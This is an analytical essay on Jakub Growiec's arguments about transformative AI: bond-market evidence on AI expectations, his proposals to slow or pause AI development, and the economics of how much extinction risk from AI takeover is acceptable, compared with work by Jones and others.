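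Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a January 2023 forum post, which noted that rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either TAI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were radically underestimating it. Growiec needs the second explanation because his replies depend on TAI being imminent.

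Rates have risen since then. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought most of the rise was probably due to central banks fighting inflation. He also thought investors were not expecting growth of 30% a year with any confidence, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

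Moderate fears of extinction would be just as hard to detect. By the formula above, a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years is about 0.35% a year, which would add only a third of a percentage point to the interest rate. On his homepage, Growiec now puts the chance of doom from AI at 85%. If that meant extinction within 30 years, it would add more than six points. So if the theory is right, investors clearly do not share his present view, but they could believe in a risk as large as Ord's without a noticeable effect on interest rates.

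The theory itself is in dispute. Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which investors differ, according to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. This can happen if AI enriches the owners of risky assets while the people who buy safe bonds gain little or lose income. Low rates would then be poor evidence that TAI is far away.

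*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in bond yields instead of their level. The July 2026 version examines 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. With so few events, the result is somewhat fragile, and leaving out certain pairs of releases makes it statistically insignificant.

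These findings count against a broad claim that bond markets ignore AI, but not against Growiec's narrower claim that markets put no visible price on extinction. Growing fear of extinction should push yields up, but yields fell. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of both. They find these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's, but cannot choose between them.

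### Three recommendations

Growiec wants governments to spend much more on research into existential risk and AI safety. He argues that the field depends on philanthropists and the goodwill of AI companies, and that this base is too narrow for a subject of such global importance.

He also wants governments to regulate the AI sector. Only a few laboratories can run experiments on the largest models, so he proposes rules requiring them to cooperate with each other and with outside researchers. He wants regulators to control access to the most powerful programs and to large amounts of computing power, since anyone training and running a misaligned TAI would need both. He thinks computing power may be easier to secure, because hackers can steal code and anyone with access to it can publish it. But he warns that even careful safeguards might not contain a misaligned TAI.

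The third recommendation is a framework for international cooperation, preferably covering the whole software industry. Software companies sell to a single world market, and data crosses borders freely. Without common rules, a company building unsafe AI could move to a "data haven" and still reach customers everywhere. Growiec would also use the framework to tax software companies, which he considers necessary to combat global inequality, and to enforce privacy and intellectual property laws. When he wrote, he saw very little coordination between countries, least of all between the United States and China.

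### Slowing down without stopping

If transformative AI is imminent, there is more reason to care about the risk, but research funding is a less reliable remedy because researchers would have little time to use it. Growiec doubts that even much better funding would solve alignment in time, so he says regulators should consider slowing AI capabilities research to let alignment research catch up.

Growiec rejects a complete stop to AI research because it would give up what he calls probably the best possible future, in which friendly AI serves humanity and protects it from other existential risks. A stop would also probably not last, because the rewards for continuing the research are enormous and countries coordinate badly.

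A slowdown does preserve most of the benefits that a ban would give up. At a discount rate of 3%, delaying a permanent stream of benefits by five years loses 14% of its present value, whereas a permanent ban loses all of it. But the incentive to cheat is much the same in both cases, since whoever breaks the rules may win the race and the market that comes with it. Growiec answers that slowing down should be possible when only a few actors can make serious progress. Regulators can monitor a few companies more easily than many, but that would make a ban easier to enforce too, so it does not explain why a slowdown would work if a ban would not.

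The number of actors may not stay small, either. If the cost of computing kept falling by 53% a year, the historical rate that Growiec and his co-authors cite in their work on growth, a given training run would cost less than a fortieth as much after five years. A few companies might still lead, but many others could by then build the systems that first worried regulators. Limits on computing power would have to tighten over time to have the same effect.

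Regulators would also have to decide when to act. Growiec admits that "there is no clear metric that would tell us when to pull the brake", and that by the time a warning comes it may be too late. This is a reason to slow AI early, but without such a metric, regulators would also struggle to tell when alignment research had caught up and the slowdown could end.

The events of 2023 did not encourage Growiec. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems bigger than GPT-4, but it had no visible effect on the AI race. Because the letter asked for voluntary restraint, its failure is weak evidence of what an enforceable rule could achieve. Governments did more later that year. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, and the European Union agreed on its AI Act in December, more than two years after the first draft. Growiec welcomed both but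 took their timing as a sign that policymakers react late.

### From slowing to pausing

In a later forum comment, Growiec went further and supported the campaign group PauseAI's proposal to pause the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), so that alignment researchers can test ideas without pressure to cut corners. He expects a pause to be hard to achieve, but points out that the barriers are social and political, not technological. The pause would still be narrower than the stop to all AI research that he rejected in 2024.

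On his homepage, Growiec calls the present the last chance to pause unsafe AI development and invites visitors to join PauseAI. He puts his p(doom) at 85%, and at over 90% if AGI arrives. These estimates weaken one of his two reasons for rejecting a stop, because a stop gives up much less expected benefit if AGI has less than a one-in-ten chance of turning out well. The main remaining objection is that a stop would not last.

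His idea of a good outcome also seems to have changed. In 2024 he thought the best future was probably one with friendly superhuman AI. Growiec's list of his writings and interviews on his university page includes a September 2026 story, *Living in 2040: What Success Looks Like*, which he describes as about a future without superintelligence. Judging by the list, slowing AI had also become a subject for general audiences in Poland by late 2026. According to the headline of a March interview, he called the lack of media debate shocking, and in September he appeared on a podcast from the radio station TOK FM about whether to slow AI down.

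## Putting numbers on the trade-off between growth and extinction

Growiec's 2024 paper left open how much risk of extinction would be too much. He and Klaus Prettner address this in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in early 2025 and revised in April 2026. Growiec's homepage lists it as a 2026 article in the journal *Economic Modelling*. They conclude that, on assumptions they consider realistic, humanity should build TAI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Several heads of AI companies have put the danger at 10% or more. The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how far above bare subsistence people are assumed to live today, and a more ordinary value raises the limit to several per cent.

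### The planner's choice

An imagined social planner chooses whichever of two futures gives humanity the higher expected welfare. In one, AI never takes over, human decisions hold back growth, and consumption rises by 1.75% a year forever with no risk of extinction. In the other, AI takes over at once and consumption grows by 5–40% a year, but humanity may die out. Growiec and Prettner use 30% growth as their main case. The hardware–software model suggests these growth rates but isn't otherwise used in the calculation.

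The planner values consumption C by a standard utility function:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, this becomes log C. C is consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, so a life at subsistence has a utility of zero. Extinction also has a utility of zero, so if it happens, people lose all the utility they would otherwise have had.

θ again measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. If θ is 1.5, utility can never exceed 2, however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates from people's behaviour are above 1. They admit that these estimates describe how individuals spread their consumption over time, which may be a poor guide to the risks humanity should accept.

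With 30% growth and a discount rate ρ of 3%, they obtain these limits:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% (1 in 87,000) | 379 years |

One passage of the article has 0.0028% for the baseline, but this is a slip, since the table and the discussion both have 0.28%.

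At θ = 1.5, the planner would give up about 0.28% of humanity's discounted future for fast growth. The other baseline results follow from this. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after year 196 carry about the same share of the total weight. Extinction in year 50 would destroy 22% of the total, so the planner accepts a higher chance of it, about 1.2%. The planner accepts a yearly risk that levels off only if it stays below about 1 in 11,000. If the yearly risk keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner never builds TAI.

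A planner with a lower discount rate wants certain extinction to be further away (613 years at a rate of 1%, 118 years at 5%). But if the risk is immediate and θ is 1, a more patient planner accepts more of it (69% at 1%, 34% at 5%), because the long boom that survivors would enjoy counts for more. Growiec and Prettner present this second effect as a general result, but it fails in their own table at θ = 1.5, where the limit is lower at 1% (0.22%) than at 3% (0.28%). This is because a patient planner also cares more about the distant future, when even slow growth would have brought people close to the ceiling.

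These limits apply to the probability of doom if AI takes over, which can be much larger than the overall p(doom). For example, Growiec and Prettner match the superforecasters' p(doom) estimate of 0.38% with a 2% chance of takeover and a 19% chance of doom if takeover happens. The planner should compare the limit with 19% rather than 0.38%.

### Where the 0.28% comes from

A few lines of algebra reproduce the baseline limit. They are a reconstruction and not part of the article. At θ = 1.5, the utility function simplifies to 2(1 − C^(−1/2)). If consumption starts at C₀ and grows at rate g, total discounted welfare is

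W = 2[1/ρ − C₀^(−1/2) / (ρ + g/2)]

The first term is the welfare people would have if they lived at the utility ceiling forever. The second is how far their actual welfare falls short of that, which faster growth reduces.

A C₀ of about 47,000 reproduces the published tables. With this value, W is 66.429 at 1.75% growth and 66.615 at 30% growth. If takeover kills everyone at once with probability p, expected welfare with TAI is (1 − p) × 66.615. The two futures are equally good when

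p = 1 − 66.429/66.615 = 0.28%

A C₀ of 47,000 means that people today consume 47,000 times the subsistence minimum and already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so TAI could add little to their utility. Even instant, infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 0.36%.

The assumption that people today live 47,000 times above subsistence is hard to believe. The number is close to an American's yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at about one dollar a year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries. If C₀ were 50 instead of 47,000, people would be at 86% of the ceiling and the acceptable risk would be about 8.8%, some thirty times higher.

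### What a year of life is worth

Jones (2023) asked the same question before Growiec and Prettner did, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He chose his utility function to match what Americans appear to pay for their own safety. Standard estimates value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year, roughly six times average yearly consumption.

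In Growiec and Prettner's model, C₀ and θ together determine the value of a year of life. With C₀ at 47,000, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption at θ = 1, about 430 at θ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at θ = 2. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the baseline value is about $17 million per year of life. The last column of this table, again a reconstruction, changes C₀ in each row so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption:

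| θ | Acceptable immediate risk, published | Acceptable immediate risk, year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner stress that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Most of that sensitivity disappears in the last column. The practical conclusion also changes, because a limit of 0.28% rules out TAI under almost every public estimate of the danger, while under a limit of 16% the answer depends on whose estimate the planner believes.

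Jones's own results are closer to the last column. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and the risk is immediate, he finds an acceptable risk of 35% when θ is almost 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. Infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. He therefore agrees with Growiec and Prettner that wealth alone cannot justify a large risk of extinction if utility has a ceiling. He also points out that people in poor countries have more to gain from growth than Americans do and would accept more risk.

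Growiec and Prettner could defend a limit below 16% on other grounds. The $10 million reflects what people pay to reduce their own chance of dying, and many would consider the end of humanity worse than eight billion separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point when they argue that a population can replace individuals who die by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction. This is a good reason to value survival more highly than Jones does, but it doesn't establish how much more, and neither does a subsistence level of a dollar a year.

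### How much to pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner also ask what society should pay to avoid extinction if nobody can stop TAI. If takeover brought a 10% chance of immediate extinction and money could remove that danger, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, at θ = 1. They chose θ = 1 to be cautious, because at a higher value the planner would give up almost all consumption.

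The share of consumption that people would keep is e^(−pρW), where W is welfare with perfectly safe TAI. (The formula printed in the article uses welfare without TAI, but the published results match the version with safe TAI.) At θ = 1, ρW equals log C₀ + g/ρ, or 10.8 + 10 = 20.8. With p = 0.1, the share is e^(−2.08) = 0.125, so people would keep an eighth of their consumption.

The planner would be giving up seven-eighths of an income that grows by 30% a year, which would leave people about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. At first they would live on an eighth of what they consume today, and after about seven years they would be back at today's level. The share of income the planner would pay depends much less on C₀ than the acceptable risk does. With a C₀ of 50, the planner would still pay 75%.

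The discount rate matters more when the danger is distant. To prevent certain extinction 100 years after takeover, the planner would give up 92% of consumption at a discount rate of 3% but only 27% at 5%. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine how fear of extinction can make people impatient, which gives them less reason to prevent it.

Growiec and Prettner overstate one of their policy claims. They write that even the very low p(doom) of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, below 0.01%, would justify paying at least 10% of consumption a year. But they calculate this from a 2% chance of doom after takeover, and in their version of LeCun's view takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening, so the overall risk is 0.01%. By the formula above, that risk would justify spending about 0.2% of consumption. For the United States alone, this is still nearly $40 billion a year, hundreds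 of times what the whole world spent on the problem in 2020. Their conclusion that the world spends too little therefore still holds, provided that the spending would reduce the risk.

Jones (2025) examines whether spending to reduce the risk would work in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He too assumes that AI is coming, but in his model spending can remove only part of the risk. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and half of it cannot be removed. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Although he counts only people alive today, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

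Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The 8.1% is a better guide to a budget than the 87.5%, which is the most that complete safety could be worth. But nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, and Jones's range for it is illustrative.

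### Longer lives

Faster growth may not be the main benefit of TAI. Jones considers an AI that also cures diseases and cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% at θ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at θ = 3. Extra consumption adds little for people near the utility ceiling, but extra years of life are worth as much as the years that extinction would take away.

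Patience strengthens this effect. In one of Jones's examples, a planner who hardly discounts the future would accept a risk of extinction of more than 90% for the same fall in mortality. This is partly because the planner adds up everyone's wellbeing, and a world in which people live twice as long eventually has more people. A planner who cared about average wellbeing, or who thought that new lives could largely replace old ones, would accept much less risk.

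Growiec and Prettner reply by treating longer lives as a reduction in the background risk of extinction, the risk from causes other than AI. They accept that such a reduction would always strengthen the case for TAI. But they argue that TAI might instead raise the background risk, for example by designing deadly pathogens, and that misaligned TAI is several orders of magnitude more dangerous than all the other causes.

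The reply does not address Jones's main point, which is about ordinary deaths. Cancer, heart disease and old age are far more likely to kill any given person than an asteroid or a nuclear winter is to kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner's planner does not count ordinary deaths, because the welfare function depends on humanity's consumption and has no term for how long each person lives. Their remark that humanity can replace individuals would have been a stronger answer, since it gives a reason to weigh extinction more heavily than the same number of ordinary deaths.

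### Is the world without TAI safe?

The planner's alternative to TAI is a world with no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to this kind of comparison. If dangerous technologies already exist, an economy that stops growing is still at risk, and growth can reduce the danger by bringing protective technologies sooner. Growth also makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

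An example with invented numbers shows how faster growth can reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years, the risk is about 2.5%.

Growiec and Prettner account for background risk by adding it to the discount rate. This changes their results little if TAI leaves that risk unchanged. If TAI removed it, even a small background risk would matter, because the 0.28% limit is so low. Removing a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would raise the limit to about 0.6%. Toby Ord's estimates imply a risk of nearly 7% this century from causes other than AI, and removing all of it would raise the limit to about 2.5%.

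But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument defends growth in general better than it defends TAI. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) made exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. A race to build TAI could fall under both exceptions. After a takeover by an AI with fixed goals, people could also no longer choose to spend more on safety.

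The calculation leaves out a middle option. Growiec and Prettner expect TAI without takeover to bring faster growth than today's, but the only safe option they give their planner is growth of 1.75%. If people could have 5% growth and stay in control, the acceptable risk of a takeover would fall from 0.28% to about 0.17%.

### The value of waiting

The model's planner can only accept TAI at its present level of risk or reject it forever. Growiec's policy proposals, first a slowdown and later a pause, fit neither option. Their value depends on how much safer TAI would become with each year of waiting, which the model does not include.

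Growiec and Prettner do not calculate how long it would be worth waiting to build TAI, but their formulas can still be used to do so. Suppose that TAI today carries a 10% risk of immediate extinction, that waiting would eventually remove this risk, and that consumption grows by 1.75% a year in the meantime. At θ = 1, the planner would wait up to about eight years, and a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 10% to 8.9%. At θ = 1.5, any wait is worthwhile, because the planner would rather never build TAI than accept a 10% risk. If a year of life is worth only six years of consumption, the planner would wait up to about 26 years at θ = 1.5.

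These waits would be shorter if the world without TAI were dangerous, or if people died in the meantime of diseases that TAI could have cured. Jones also leaves delay out of his 2023 model. He notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling, and that calculations like his apply from then on. Tom Houlden added a pause for safety work to Jones's model in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and the corrected version shows that some pause is best for certain parameter values.
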